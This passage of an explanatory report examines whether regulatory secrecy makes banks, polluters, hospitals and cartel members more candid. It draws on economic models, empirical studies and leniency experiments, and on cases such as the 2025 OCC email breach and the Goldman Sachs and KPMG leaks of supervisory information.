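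Suppose escaping the capital requirement is worth $10 million to a weak bank, and m is 0.6 again. A lie then has a 40% chance of gaining the bank $10 million and a 60% chance of getting it fined. With any fine above about $6.7 million, the bank would lose money on average by lying, and the regulator no longer has to offer leniency. If the check exposed only one lie in ten, the fine would have to exceed $90 million.

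Berlin concludes that secrecy would always be best if regulators could impose very large penalties, since honesty would then require almost no sacrifice. This seems hasty, because the same penalties should also persuade a weak bank to admit its problems to a regulator that publishes everything, so secrecy would add little candor. Mehran and Spatt's proposal to combine disclosure with heavier penalties makes sense when such penalties are possible.

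Penalties for lying work less well on a bank close to failure. If publication could set off a run, the bank has far more than $10 million to gain from lying, and a bank that expects to collapse anyway has little reason to fear a fine. A regulator also has to prove that the bank lied. Managers who never looked into the property loans can truthfully answer that they know of no problem, so heavy penalties for lying may just encourage managers not to look.

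### Secrecy and immunity

Research on self-reporting is mostly about how much lower the punishment for a violation must be for those who confess. In Kaplow and Shavell's model (*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, 1994), which doesn't involve secrecy, people report a harmful act only if the penalty for reporting is no higher than the expected penalty for staying silent. A company with a 20% chance of being caught and fined $1 million would confess for a fine of up to $200,000. The agency saves the cost of investigating companies that confess, and the law deters violations as well as it would without self-reporting.

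Secrecy matters when other people can use a company's confession against it. Suppose the company's victims would win $500,000 in damages if they learned of the violation. If the company stays silent, it has a 20% chance of losing $1.5 million, which is an average cost of $300,000. If it confesses and the victims can read the report, it loses at least $500,000. The company therefore stays silent even if the agency offers immunity, a promise not to punish a violation that the company itself reports. The law could solve this by keeping the report from the victims, or by letting them read it but limiting what a company that confesses has to pay them to less than $300,000.

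Secrecy may not make a firm more candid if the firm fears penalties from the regulator itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, describe how the brewer Coors reviewed its Colorado operations and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have found by itself. Coors would still have faced those fines if the department had kept the report from everyone else.

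Pfaff and Sanchirico ask whether a firm will look for violations at all, since looking leaves a paper trail. In their numerical example, an agency detects 30% of violations at firms that have investigated themselves and 15% at firms that haven't. Suppose a leak does $3 million of harm and would cost $2 million to fix. If the fine is $10 million, a firm that knows about the leak faces an expected penalty of $3 million, so it fixes the leak. A firm that hasn't looked faces an expected penalty of only $1.5 million, so it does better by staying ignorant, even if an audit is free.

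The article's ideal solution is to fine the ignorant firm $20 million, so that both firms expect to pay for the full harm. The agency usually can't tell which firms have investigated, but how it caught a firm is a clue. In the example, incriminating documents turn up in 70% of cases against firms that investigated and 20% of cases against firms that didn't. The agency could therefore fine a firm $4 million when it finds such a document and $24 million when it doesn't. Either kind of firm then expects to pay $3 million, the full harm. (The article gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but its arithmetic works only if the fine is one and a third times the harm.)

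A regulator's secrecy duty differs from an audit privilege, which keeps a firm's internal compliance audit from being used as evidence against it. Pfaff and Sanchirico count 21 American states that had passed some form of audit privilege, some of which also offered immunity. The privilege limits how others can use the audit, while immunity limits the firm's punishment regardless of the evidence, so a firm might need one or both.

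They also propose lower fines for firms that confess, but a firm may confess selectively. It could report a few moderate leaks, hoping the agency will stop looking before it finds the worst one.

Cartels most directly challenge the idea that confessions need secrecy. A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, and competition authorities reduce or cancel the fine for a member that reports it. The confessor can still face claims for damages. Under the general EU rules, customers could demand their whole loss from any one member, and they tended to choose the confessor because it didn't dispute the finding against it. A 2014 EU directive therefore forbade courts to order the disclosure of these confessions and limited the confessor's liability, mostly to the firms it had traded with.

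Marvão and Spagnolo (2015) argue in *On Leniency, Damages and Deterrence* that only the limit on liability was necessary. In *Leniency and Damages*, their working paper with Buccirossi, confessions and compensation both increase if the confessor pays as little as possible and victims can read the entire file, including the confession.

Suppose, for example, that a cartel of two firms cost its customers €100 million. Without the confession, the customers can prove only €40 million, and each firm pays €20 million. If the customers can read the confession and the confessor is exempt, the other firm pays the full €100 million. Each firm then has a much stronger reason to confess first, and the customers get all their money back. VoxEU's *Leniency, damages, and EU competition policy* points to a similar Hungarian rule from 2011, under which the confessor paid damages only if all the other cartel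 members went bankrupt.

The result depends on there being another culprit who can pay the victims. A bank that admits to misleading its borrowers usually acted alone, so exempting it from damages would leave the borrowers with no one to recover their losses from. When only one firm is at fault, immunity from lawsuits can leave victims even worse off than secrecy does, because it blocks claims they might have proved without the confession.

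Immunity also can't protect firms from everyone they fear. A legislature can cancel a fine or cap damages, but it can't order depositors to leave their money in a bank they no longer trust, or make a competitor forget a formula. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for information that could cause a run or help a rival. Where a firm mainly fears fines or lawsuits, the law can reduce the fines or damages for firms that confess and still let the public see the file.

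### What data could test

If firms stay quiet because they fear outsiders will learn about their problems, a new secrecy law should make weak firms report more but have little effect on healthy ones. Most of the extra reports should be about problems that inspectors would have struggled to find. An equal rise among all firms would suggest another cause, such as an agency campaign to encourage reporting.

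Researchers could separate the effect of secrecy from that of immunity by comparing states that adopted only an audit privilege with states that also offered immunity. If reports rise only in the states with immunity, firms were probably more afraid of the agency than of the public. Hungary's rule offers a similar comparison for cartels, but the small number of cases makes it difficult. Marvão and Spagnolo count only 20 cartels discovered in the EU and the United States in five years, and a single country would have far fewer.

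The number of reports can rise because firms are more honest, because they audit themselves more, or because they are confessing to small violations to hide large ones, so counting reports isn't enough to measure candor. A better test would be to inspect firms at random and record how often they knew of a serious problem and hadn't reported it.

If Berlin's model is right, banks that volunteer bad news should get gentler treatment than banks whose problems the examiner uncovers, and the difference should shrink as the regulator's models improve. Testing this would require examination files, and Mehran and Spatt complain that only researchers inside the agencies can see them.

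Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the Environmental Protection Agency run something like a controlled experiment, with different versions of its self-audit policy in different regions or industries. They admit this would be expensive, especially if one of the policies turned out to be seriously flawed.

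## Do firms tell regulators more when the law protects what they say?

No published study appears to compare how much banks tell their examiners with and without rules on confidential supervisory information (CSI). Such a study would be hard to do because the rules cover every bank that the federal agencies supervise, so there are no unprotected banks for comparison, and outsiders can't read the examination files. The available evidence comes from studies of polluters, hospitals and price-fixing cartels, in which legal protection differed from place to place or researchers varied it in a laboratory.

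Most of this evidence concerns immunity or exposure to lawsuits, and only the hospital research deals directly with secrecy. Overall, the evidence gives little support to the idea that secrecy alone makes organisations report more. There is better evidence that they report when they think the authorities will catch them anyway, when they can be penalised for staying silent, or when they have less to lose by confessing.

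### Polluters that report themselves

In December 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives civil penalties for a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. According to Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the EPA has consistently refused to also grant an audit privilege, although companies feared it would use their audit reports to hunt for violations.

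*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) counts 26 states that went further than the EPA by granting an audit privilege, complete immunity or both, and another 17 that only copied the EPA's reduced penalties. Researchers can therefore compare companies that had different protection under the same federal policy.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) came closest to measuring candor, because it examined which facilities reported their own violations under the Audit Policy. Facilities disclosed more after inspections and enforcement. Short and Toffel found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure, but none that an audit privilege did. The effect of inspections makes sense, because a company that was just inspected has more reason to think the agency will find the violation anyway.

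Public records can undercount disclosures. Stafford found that the EPA's office for six Midwestern states listed 31 self-disclosure cases on its website, but only seven of them were in the agency's public docket for the policy. Cases can take years to reach the docket, and some never do, because regulators may drop a case when the company qualifies for full relief. Researchers who rely on the docket could therefore miss disclosures that earned full relief.

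The violations that companies disclose also tend to be relatively minor, such as a failure to send the EPA a required report. Stafford describes a 2004 study in which Pfaff and Sanchirico found this by comparing disclosed violations with violations in general. A bank supervisor who hopes to hear about the worst loans would learn little from more disclosures like these.

Because the disclosure data were patchy, Stafford studied data on inspections and detected violations instead. She followed about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed large amounts of hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001. She estimated each facility's chance of being inspected in a given year, controlling for its waste, past record and state. Inspections were less likely in states with an audit privilege or a general policy on self-disclosure, and more likely in states with immunity.

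Guerrero and Innes studied pollution using 22,408 observations of 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003. Their method in effect compares each industry in each state with itself before and after a new law, while allowing for national trends. The table shows the estimated change in toxic emissions, as a share of the average, from two versions of their model, the second of which accounts for the previous year's emissions.

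| State law | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Audit privilege | 15.7% lower | 8.1% lower |
| Complete immunity | 11.7% higher | 4.5% higher |
| Reduced penalties, small businesses only | 8.7% lower | 11% lower |

Guerrero and Innes think privilege encourages companies to audit themselves, and audits help them find and fix leaks. Complete immunity also encourages audits, but companies then have less to lose from violations, so they take less care to avoid them. As in Stafford's study, the number of inspections fell with privilege and reduced penalties and rose with complete immunity.

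The effects of privilege and immunity are hard to separate in these data because Guerrero and Innes count only six states that had one without the other. Adding their two estimates suggests that a state with both laws had about 4% less pollution than a state with neither, so immunity looks harmful mainly when compared with privilege alone.

Privilege went with less pollution even though, as Short and Toffel found, it didn't lead to more disclosure. One possible explanation is that companies audited themselves and fixed what they found without telling regulators. The fall in inspections could mean that companies were cleaner, or that the privilege kept useful evidence from inspectors and made visits less worthwhile. Guerrero and Innes allow for the second possibility in their theory. Their emissions figures also come from the companies themselves, so less honest reporting could look like less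 pollution.

Guerrero and Innes give several reasons why their results might differ from Stafford's. Her compliance measure counts a facility as a violator if inspectors found any violation that year, from a missing form to a serious leak. Better paperwork could therefore improve measured compliance while pollution got worse. She also held each state's total number of inspections constant, which would hide a statewide drop in inspections caused by a new law. In a later study (2006), Stafford looked at disclosure itself and found that self-policing policies generally made it more likely. This is compatible with Short and Toffel's results if the policies worked mainly by reducing penalties.

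None of this research is a good test of secrecy. An audit privilege restricts the regulator itself, whereas bank secrecy lets the supervisor use everything it learns and restricts other people. A bank examiner can also demand the internal audit reports, so the environmental results on privilege and immunity carry over best to problems that examiners' requests don't cover. The effect of inspections on disclosure should carry over more easily, because examiners visit banks regularly and a bank can expect them to find a lot on their own.

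### Hospitals that discipline doctors

American hospitals have their doctors judge one another's work, a process called peer review. A hospital that finds a surgeon incompetent can restrict or end the surgeon's right to practise there. A 1986 federal law requires the hospital to report any such restriction lasting more than 30 days to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which other hospitals must consult before taking the surgeon on. The hospital is like a bank that must tell its supervisor about a problem its own staff discovered.

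Legislators worried that doctors wouldn't criticise colleagues in a review if they could be sued for it. *Hospital Quality Improvement* (Benson, Benson and Stein, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of legal protection for these reviews. Immunity here protects reviewers from lawsuits, such as one by the doctor they criticised, but doesn't excuse the reviewers' own violations. A privilege keeps the review committee's discussions out of malpractice cases. Confidentiality rules stop people from revealing the discussions outside court. Federal law provides some immunity in every state, and most states add all three protections in varying strengths.

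Scheutzow (1999), in *State Medical Peer Review*, tested whether hospitals reported more doctors in states with stronger legal protection. Scheutzow graded each state's immunity, privilege and confidentiality laws, and its penalties for hospitals that failed to report. A university team compared these grades with five years of hospital reports covering 3,328 disciplinary actions. The team could give Scheutzow only statistical summaries because its contract with the federal health department required it to keep the hospitals' identities secret.

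The article's subtitle, "High Cost But No Benefit", summarises Scheutzow's view of the protections. According to Benson and colleagues, only a strong penalty for failing to report affected the number of reports. This is the most direct evidence against the candor argument in any of these fields, because the study counted what organisations told an authority under stronger and weaker secrecy.

The result for penalties is hard to interpret because Scheutzow put only three states in the top group: California, New Jersey and West Virginia. California and West Virginia could fine a hospital up to $10,000. New Jersey and West Virginia were also among the few states with no effective peer review privilege. New Jersey had none, and Scheutzow graded West Virginia as having none because the doctor under review could waive it. Hospitals may have been responding to the fines or to something else about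 those states.

The study also assumes that more peer review leads to more reports. Scheutzow admits that the best system might catch a doctor's problems early and arrange extra training, so that the hospital never has to restrict the doctor. If secrecy helped reviewers do that, reports could stay level or fall while patients became safer. Scheutzow kept the assumption because hospitals made so few reports compared with the number of malpractice cases and other signs of incompetence.

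The study also had no state without any protection to use as a comparison, because federal immunity applied to every hospital and federal law made reports to the data bank confidential. Its results can therefore suggest that extra secrecy made no difference, but not that hospitals would have reported as much without any secrecy.

Hospitals could also avoid reporting without breaking the law. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found widespread under-reporting to the data bank. KFF Health News' *Many U.S. Hospitals Fail To Report Physician Disciplinary Cases to National Databank* includes the report author's account of some of the methods. Some hospitals kept restrictions shorter than 30 days, and others gave a doctor a "leave of absence" instead of a suspension. The 1986 law lets the government withdraw federal immunity from a hospital that persistently fails to report, but Benson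 and colleagues say it never has.

Benson and colleagues want legislators to abolish all statutory protections for peer review. They argue that secrecy lets committees clear bad doctors and punish good ones unfairly, because nobody outside can check. The study they cited on what affects reporting was still Scheutzow's, which was then 17 years old.

The hospital evidence applies fairly well to information that firms must report by law, where a credible penalty for not reporting seems to matter more than extra secrecy. It applies less well to conversations with an inspector. The state laws mainly protect what doctors say to each other, whereas a bank examiner can order the bank to change.

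### Cartels in the laboratory

Competition authorities depend heavily on confessions because cartels operate in secret. Under leniency programmes, the first firm to confess usually escapes the fine, but its customers can still sue. Researchers can't tell how many real cartels stay silent for fear of these lawsuits, because they see only the cartels that are discovered, so some use laboratory experiments, where they can observe every cartel that participants form.

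In *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity*, Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues (2021) recruited 192 students in Düsseldorf and put them in groups of three to play rival firms. In each round the firms chose prices from 101 to 110 for a product that cost 100 to make, and the firm with the lowest price got all the sales. If all three agreed to discuss prices, they formed a cartel. Any member could then pay one point to report it, and the first to report paid no fine. If nobody reported the cartel, the authority had a 15% chance of discovering it in each round. The fine was 10% of a firm's revenue for that round.

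In the main sessions, the students played the early rounds without damages claims and the later rounds with them. A cartel that came to light in the later rounds had a 95% chance of having to repay 60% of everything it had overcharged since it began. Leniency cancelled only the fine, and the three members split the damages equally even if one of them had confessed. If they had charged 110 for five rounds, each would owe nine points in damages, compared with a fine of about 3.7.

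Some groups could send each other only proposed prices, while others could chat freely. In the price-only groups, the share of cartel members who reported fell from 46.2% to 29.6% once damages applied. This is weak evidence, because a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten if damages had no effect. The researchers found no difference in reporting between these groups and others that had played with damages from the start.

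In further sessions, the researchers exempted the first firm to report from damages and made the other two pay its share. The reporting rate rose to 68.9%, from 43% in earlier rounds when all three members of the same groups shared the damages. The main sessions had produced a rate of 29.6% under the same shared-damages rules, which suggests how much the rate varies between small sets of groups. Still, the rate with the exemption was well above both.

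Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, ran a similar experiment in France with 118 students. Firms were in pairs and could chat freely, and they could confess after the authority had announced an investigation, as many real firms do. Besides the exemption, the experiment tested a public fund, financed by fines, that paid the confessing firm's share of the damages so that the other firm didn't have to.

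| Who pays the damages | Bodnar and colleagues, price messages only | Bodnar and colleagues, free chat | Brisset and Peterlé, free chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damages | 46.2% reported | 10.3% | 30.1% |
| All members share them | 29.6% | 0% | 11.0% |
| All except the first to report | 68.9% | Not tested | 13.0% |
| A public fund pays the confessing firm's share | Not tested | Not tested | 17.9% |

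Damages reduced reporting in both experiments, but the exemption helped much less in France. One likely reason is that either firm in a French pair could profit from reporting once the other had broken their price agreement, whereas in the German design only the firm that broke the agreement had a financial reason to report. Free chat may also matter, because people who have talked and built some trust seem less willing to report each other. Bodnar and colleagues tested the exemption only in groups that exchanged prices.

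The French results are also statistically fragile. When Brisset and Peterlé treated each pair of students as one observation, none of the differences in reporting was significant. But when they analyzed individual decisions, they found significantly less reporting if the firms shared the damages or the exemption applied. The effect of the public fund was significant in only one of the two versions of that analysis.

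The two experiments had opposite results on whether damages prevent cartels. In the German groups that exchanged only prices, the share of rounds with a cartel fell from 23.8% to 6.3% once damages applied. In France, the share rose from 26.5% to 48.3% when the firms shared the damages. Brisset and Peterlé suggest that damages made partners more trustworthy, because each knew the other had less to gain by confessing.

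An announced investigation increased reporting under every rule in the French experiment. Without damages, firms reported 27.1% of the time when there was no investigation and 50% when there was one. With shared damages, the rate rose from 6.6% to 23.8%. This result fits what Short and Toffel found among polluters, and it is probably the one that applies best to bank examinations, where the authority is already on site.

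Both experiments test exposure to lawsuits and leave out secrecy. In each, customers recover the same amount whether or not they can read the confession. Brisset and Peterlé say they deliberately set aside how claimants might use the confession. A test of secrecy would hold the rules on who pays constant and vary whether the confession helps customers prove a larger loss. The players were also students with a few euros at stake. They always knew whether they belonged to a cartel, whereas a bank's managers may not know about its worst problem.

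### Why did European cartels confess less?

The EU's 2014 Damages Directive shields firms' confessions (leniency statements) from claimants and limits the damages the first firm to confess can owe. Even so, leniency applications in OECD members' jurisdictions fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, and most regions followed the same trend, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023).

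The directive kept a firm's confession secret, but it was also meant to make it easier for customers to sue, which increased the risk of confessing. Its results therefore don't show that secrecy failed. Keeping the statement secret also does little to prevent a lawsuit. Once a competition authority announces that a cartel existed, customers know whom to sue and can rely on the authority's decision. Brisset and Peterlé cite a count of 299 damages actions in Europe, about 98% of which followed such a decision.

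Lufthansa's experience shows how large the remaining risk can be. The airline reported a cartel in air cargo and paid no fine. In 2014, before member states had put the directive into effect, the German railway company Deutsche Bahn sued it for €1.76 billion. That was more than twice the €776 million in total fines that the European Commission eventually imposed on the cartel's other members. Even if a court had ordered Lufthansa's statement kept secret, the airline would still have had reason to fear such a claim.

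Some evidence suggests that the fear of lawsuits reduced applications. The fall accelerated in several jurisdictions that had recently introduced private damages claims, according to an article on the OECD's figures in Competition Policy International (2022). But applications fell just as sharply in the United States, where customers have been able to sue cartels for about a century, so new lawsuits in Europe can't explain the fall there.

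Another possibility is that firms became less afraid of discovery. Cartel members who expect no inspection have little reason to race each other to confess. According to the same article, authorities worldwide were also opening fewer investigations on their own initiative. The lawyer Funke writes in *The leniency comeback* that the pandemic almost halted surprise inspections of companies in some places, and that applications reached their lowest point in 2020.

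The starting point may be misleading too. Funke argues that the mid-2010s were an unusual peak, because investigations of car-parts cartels led many companies to confess, often to several offences each. More countries also had leniency programmes by then, so one cartel could produce applications in many places. Firms may later have decided that applying wasn't worth the effort, since some authorities require a firm to leave the cartel immediately, while others want it to stay until they are ready to search the other members' offices.

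There may also have been fewer cartels to report. Companies have improved their internal checks, and the prospect of both fines and damages may have deterred some from colluding. If 30 of 100 cartels confess in one year and 20 of 50 confess a few years later, applications fall by a third even though the share of cartels that confess rises from 30% to 40%. In the German experiment, groups exchanging only prices formed new cartels about 21% of the time without damages and 2% with them, so an authority would have received far fewer reports even if members had been just as willing to confess.

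The recovery in leniency applications since 2020 makes lawsuits look less important. Funke reports that the European Commission received twice as many applications in 2022 as in 2021, and three times as many as in 2020. During the same two years, courts in Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain were awarding damages to cartel victims. Authorities were also carrying out more inspections again, which supports the view that firms confess when they expect to be caught.

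Leniency applications continued to recover in 2023, reaching 383, the most since 2016, across the jurisdictions that the OECD (2025) tracks. But there were fewer applications in 2022–2024 than in 2015–2017, according to a longer OECD comparison that excludes American leniency figures. Surprise inspections and fines also fell over that period. In 2025, confessions started only 11% of enforcement actions worldwide, according to the law-firm survey *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026). Complaints started 32%, authorities opened 25% on their own initiative, and the origin of 29% could not be established.

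The directive protected leniency statements during both the fall in applications and the recovery, so the totals can't show how many firms would have confessed without that protection. Both changes are therefore weak evidence about whether secrecy encourages firms to confess.

The Commission's procedures suggest that it thinks secrecy matters to firms. Companies traditionally made their leniency statements aloud at its offices in Brussels, and more recently they have been able to make them through an online system. According to Funke, both methods are meant to ensure that only the Commission holds a copy. A court outside the EU, where the directive offers no protection, might be able to obtain a copy kept on the company's own servers.

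## What happens when a regulator's secrecy fails?

A legal duty of secrecy binds the people who hold a regulator's files, but it can't stop hackers, and some officials break it. In the United States, intruders read the email of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for almost two years, and examiners and inspectors have passed documents to firms that hired their former colleagues.

### The break-in at the OCC

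The intruders got into the OCC's email system through an account with administrator privileges. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) cited people familiar with the matter and a draft letter to Congress in reporting that the hackers had access to about 103 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails from May 2023 until early 2025. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* gives June 2023 as the start. The accounts included those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors.

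Microsoft noticed the activity and warned the OCC on February 11, 2025. The agency disabled the account the next day. In its first public notice, on February 26, the OCC (2025) reported a "limited number of affected email accounts" and no sign of any effect on the financial sector. On April 8, the OCC (2025) notified Congress of a major incident and said the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. The agency's acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

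Hood wrote to the heads of the banks on April 14 to confirm that the intruder had accessed information supplied by banks as well as the agency's own non-public information (OCC, 2025). The OCC was still reading through the stolen messages and checking whether any had appeared on the dark web. It promised to tell each bank whose information the intruder had accessed.

The banks worried most that the emails might help someone attack them. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that banks regularly gave the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses. Some also gave it the contents of National Security Letters, secret government demands for information that can name the targets of terrorism and espionage investigations. In mid-April the OCC still hadn't told banks what kinds of data the hackers had taken, and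 some banks had learned from the press how serious the breach was.

### How the banks responded

Robertson and colleagues, citing unnamed sources, reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had stopped sending information to the OCC electronically. Banking Dive, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Bank of America had also paused sharing, but Bursztynsky wrote in *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau* that the bank was moving to electronic channels it considered more secure.

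Citigroup didn't limit what it shared. Robertson and colleagues noted that the bank was under tighter oversight than its peers because of an OCC order, which may have made it reluctant to resist. Banking Dive's source said the reason was that Citigroup didn't normally send classified information by email, and both explanations could be true.

The OCC said its on-site examiners still had access to the bank information they needed. An examiner in JPMorgan's offices could presumably still open a loan file on the bank's system, even though the bank would no longer email a copy.

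David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the banks' move "historic" and a sign that the agency's examination authority had fundamentally broken down. That seems too strong if examiners could still see the files. Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow (2025) that the banks' position wasn't crazy, because they also owe confidentiality to others. But the alternatives were clumsy. Banks could deliver paper or flash drives, or use an encrypted file-sharing platform, which advisers thought was safer than email and less tedious than couriers.

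The episode offers some support for one part of the candor argument, that firms care whether a regulator can actually keep a secret. The OCC had the same legal duties in April 2025 as in January, yet at least two of the country's largest banks changed how they supplied information to it. A stricter confidentiality statute wouldn't have reassured them, because their complaint was about the security of the OCC's computers.

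But these reports contain no evidence that a bank refused to answer an examiner's question or hid a bad loan. Managers may have volunteered less in conversation, though nobody outside could have observed that. The banks were also reacting to a threat from hackers, so a bank that won't email its network diagram may still be quite willing to discuss its property loans. Their reaction is a poor guide to how they would behave if they feared depositors or plaintiffs.

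### What the agencies promised in 2026

More than a year later, in July 2026, the regulators issued a joint statement that largely made the banks' improvised response official. It asks examiners to consider reading highly sensitive material at the bank or on its systems. OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026) confirms that the approach also covers community banks.

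Suppose an examiner agrees to use the bank's computer to read a penetration test report. If the examiner then decides the agency needs a copy for its records, the request has to go through the examiner's superiors. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC may accept a redacted or summary version instead, if that satisfies their legal requirements. A bank that disagrees with how the examiner handles the report can raise it with the agency.

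This limits what a thief can steal from the regulator, but it also makes supervision harder. An examiner who leaves without the report can't easily compare it with next year's, and a colleague who doubts the conclusion has to go back to the bank to check it. A summary written by the bank is worse, because the bank decides what to leave out.

The approach would also have protected only part of what the OCC lost. The agencies' list of highly sensitive information is open-ended, but its examples are mostly technical and don't include the financial information that the OCC described to Congress. Examiners also can't leave their own findings at the bank, since the agency has to keep records of its judgments, and protecting those files still depends on the agency's own security.

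The joint statement's promise to notify banks within 72 hours is weaker than the one in the agencies' press release. In the release, the FDIC (2026) and the other two regulators promised notice no later than 72 hours "after discovery". Under the joint statement, the 72 hours begin only when the agency has a reasonable basis to believe a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. Legal considerations can delay notice further.

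The difference would have mattered in 2025. The OCC confirmed the break-in on February 12, so a 72-hour deadline that ran from discovery would have expired on February 15. In mid-April the agency was still working out whose information was in the emails, so under the wording of the joint statement, the 72 hours might not have started for many banks by then.

Banks must report a serious security incident to their regulators within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). That rule is binding, but the agencies expressly stated that their own promise gives banks no enforceable rights. The American Bankers Association still welcomed the promise. Its cybersecurity chief, Paul Benda, told ABA Banking Journal that the commitments were "meaningful progress" and that regulators and banks share a responsibility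 to protect data from hostile states.

### Documents that reached Goldman Sachs

On-site review does little to stop an official who wants to leak. Rohit Bansal spent seven years as a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York before joining Goldman Sachs in July 2014. Goldman assigned him to advise a bank he had examined, according to CFO. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, sent him confidential documents, including information about that bank.

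Bansal, a banker at Goldman Sachs, received 35 confidential Federal Reserve documents on around 20 occasions, according to Wealth Professional's *Banker sentenced over Fed leak*. He shared the information with colleagues, hoping to impress his bosses. The scheme ended after a Goldman partner reported it to the authorities, according to the Daily Herald.

Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanor theft, and neither went to prison. Prosecutors wanted prison for Bansal, but the judge gave him two years' probation, reasoning that the internet had already ruined his reputation. The Federal Reserve (2015) also barred him from banking for life. In *Criminal Conviction*, a letter from the New York Fed, Greene (2016) told Gross that his conviction automatically brought a ban too.

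Goldman paid far more, starting with $50 million to New York State in a settlement described in Fox Business' *Goldman Sachs To Pay $50 Milion Fine To NY Regulator* (2015). It also admitted failing to supervise its staff properly and agreed to abstain from regulatory consulting for three years. The Federal Reserve (2016) then fined Goldman another $36.3 million, finding that its staff had used confidential supervisory information (CSI) in presentations to win clients, and that the firm had lacked adequate policies and training since at least 2012, two years before Bansal arrived.

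The Federal Reserve also sought a fine and a lifetime ban against Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director. That case took almost six years and ended when Jiampietro agreed to the ban. The Federal Reserve (2022) mentioned no fine when it announced the result.

Goldman would have profited from the leak by appearing to know what regulators thought, since a bank would prefer an adviser that could predict its next examination. This danger is different from a bank run or a stolen formula, and it arises because examiners' knowledge is valuable to the firms that might hire them.

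### Inspection plans that reached KPMG

A firm may also want to know what its own regulator plans to do. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit, to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. The PCAOB inspects a sample of each firm's audits and keeps its selection secret until shortly before the inspection. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired PCAOB staff who brought confidential plans with them and obtained more from a former colleague still at the board.

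KPMG partners used the lists to review the chosen audits, and in some cases revise the paperwork, before the inspections. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training tests.

The Goldman documents exposed a bank's dealings with its supervisor, whereas the KPMG lists made the inspection itself unreliable. If inspectors check 50 audits out of 1,000 and find few faults, they can normally conclude that the other 950 are probably sound, but not if the firm knew which 50 to tidy up. Secrecy of this kind lets the regulator see how a firm works when it isn't expecting an inspection, though it doesn't make the firm more candid.

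### Can an official steal information from the government?

Gross's offense was theft and conversion of government property. The federal law, 18 U.S.C. 641, punishes anyone who steals a "record, voucher, money, or thing of value" belonging to the United States, or who disposes of one without authority. It also punishes anyone who knowingly receives stolen government property and means to profit from it. It therefore covers more people than the Trade Secrets Act, which applies mainly to federal employees.

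Prosecuting a leak under section 641 depends on treating the information as the government's property. This is difficult because an agency whose official leaks an examination finding loses only the secrecy. Two court decisions have made such prosecutions much harder.

In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court threw out the fraud convictions of New Jersey officials who had closed traffic lanes leading to a bridge to punish a local mayor. It reasoned that they had misused their power to regulate traffic but hadn't tried to obtain property. The Second Circuit applied that reasoning to a leak in *United States v. Blaszczak*. A consultant had learned from a federal health agency about planned changes to Medicare payments, and hedge fund traders used the information to bet on the affected companies' shares. After *Kelly*, the Justice Department changed its position and conceded that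 confidential government information typically must have economic value in the agency's own hands to count as property under the fraud laws. It said that a related but not necessarily identical test applies to a "thing of value" under section 641. In 2022 the Second Circuit reversed the convictions that depended on treating the health agency's plans as property or a thing of value.

Under this approach, the information's value to the person who gets it doesn't matter. The Medicare plans were valuable to traders, but the health agency had them only because it regulates. A bank examiner's findings seem much the same. The New York Fed doesn't sell its opinions of banks, so a lawyer defending someone like Gross today would have a serious argument that he stole nothing of value. The prosecution could answer that he handed over actual documents, and that section 641 lists a "record" separately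 from a "thing of value". That answer might work for a stolen report but would be much weaker for a secret passed on in conversation.

The KPMG case raises a similar problem, because prosecutors charged wire fraud, which also requires that what was taken be property. An inspection list is useful to a regulator because firms don't know what will be inspected, and it's hard to see what economic value the list has beyond that.

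The OCC cited both decisions in its August 2026 proposal to explain why it wants to remove the reference to section 641 from its disclosure rules. It argued that the reference discourages banks from sharing information and may conflict with the case law, and that only the Justice Department can prosecute under section 641. The proposal would further weaken the property theory by treating supervisory information as the OCC's property only when the agency possesses it. The current rules treat it as the OCC's property wherever it is.

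The change wouldn't make leaks legal. The OCC could still refer a case to prosecutors, though it expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances, and it would still have to report leaks by its own staff to the Treasury or the inspector general. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* says the proposal signals that banks generally won't face prosecution for accidental or good-faith disclosures. The law firm warns that the OCC would keep its civil powers, and that trading on supervisory secrets may break other laws. The OCC doesn't seem to have finished removing the old theory from its paperwork, because a model court document attached to the proposal still cites section 641.

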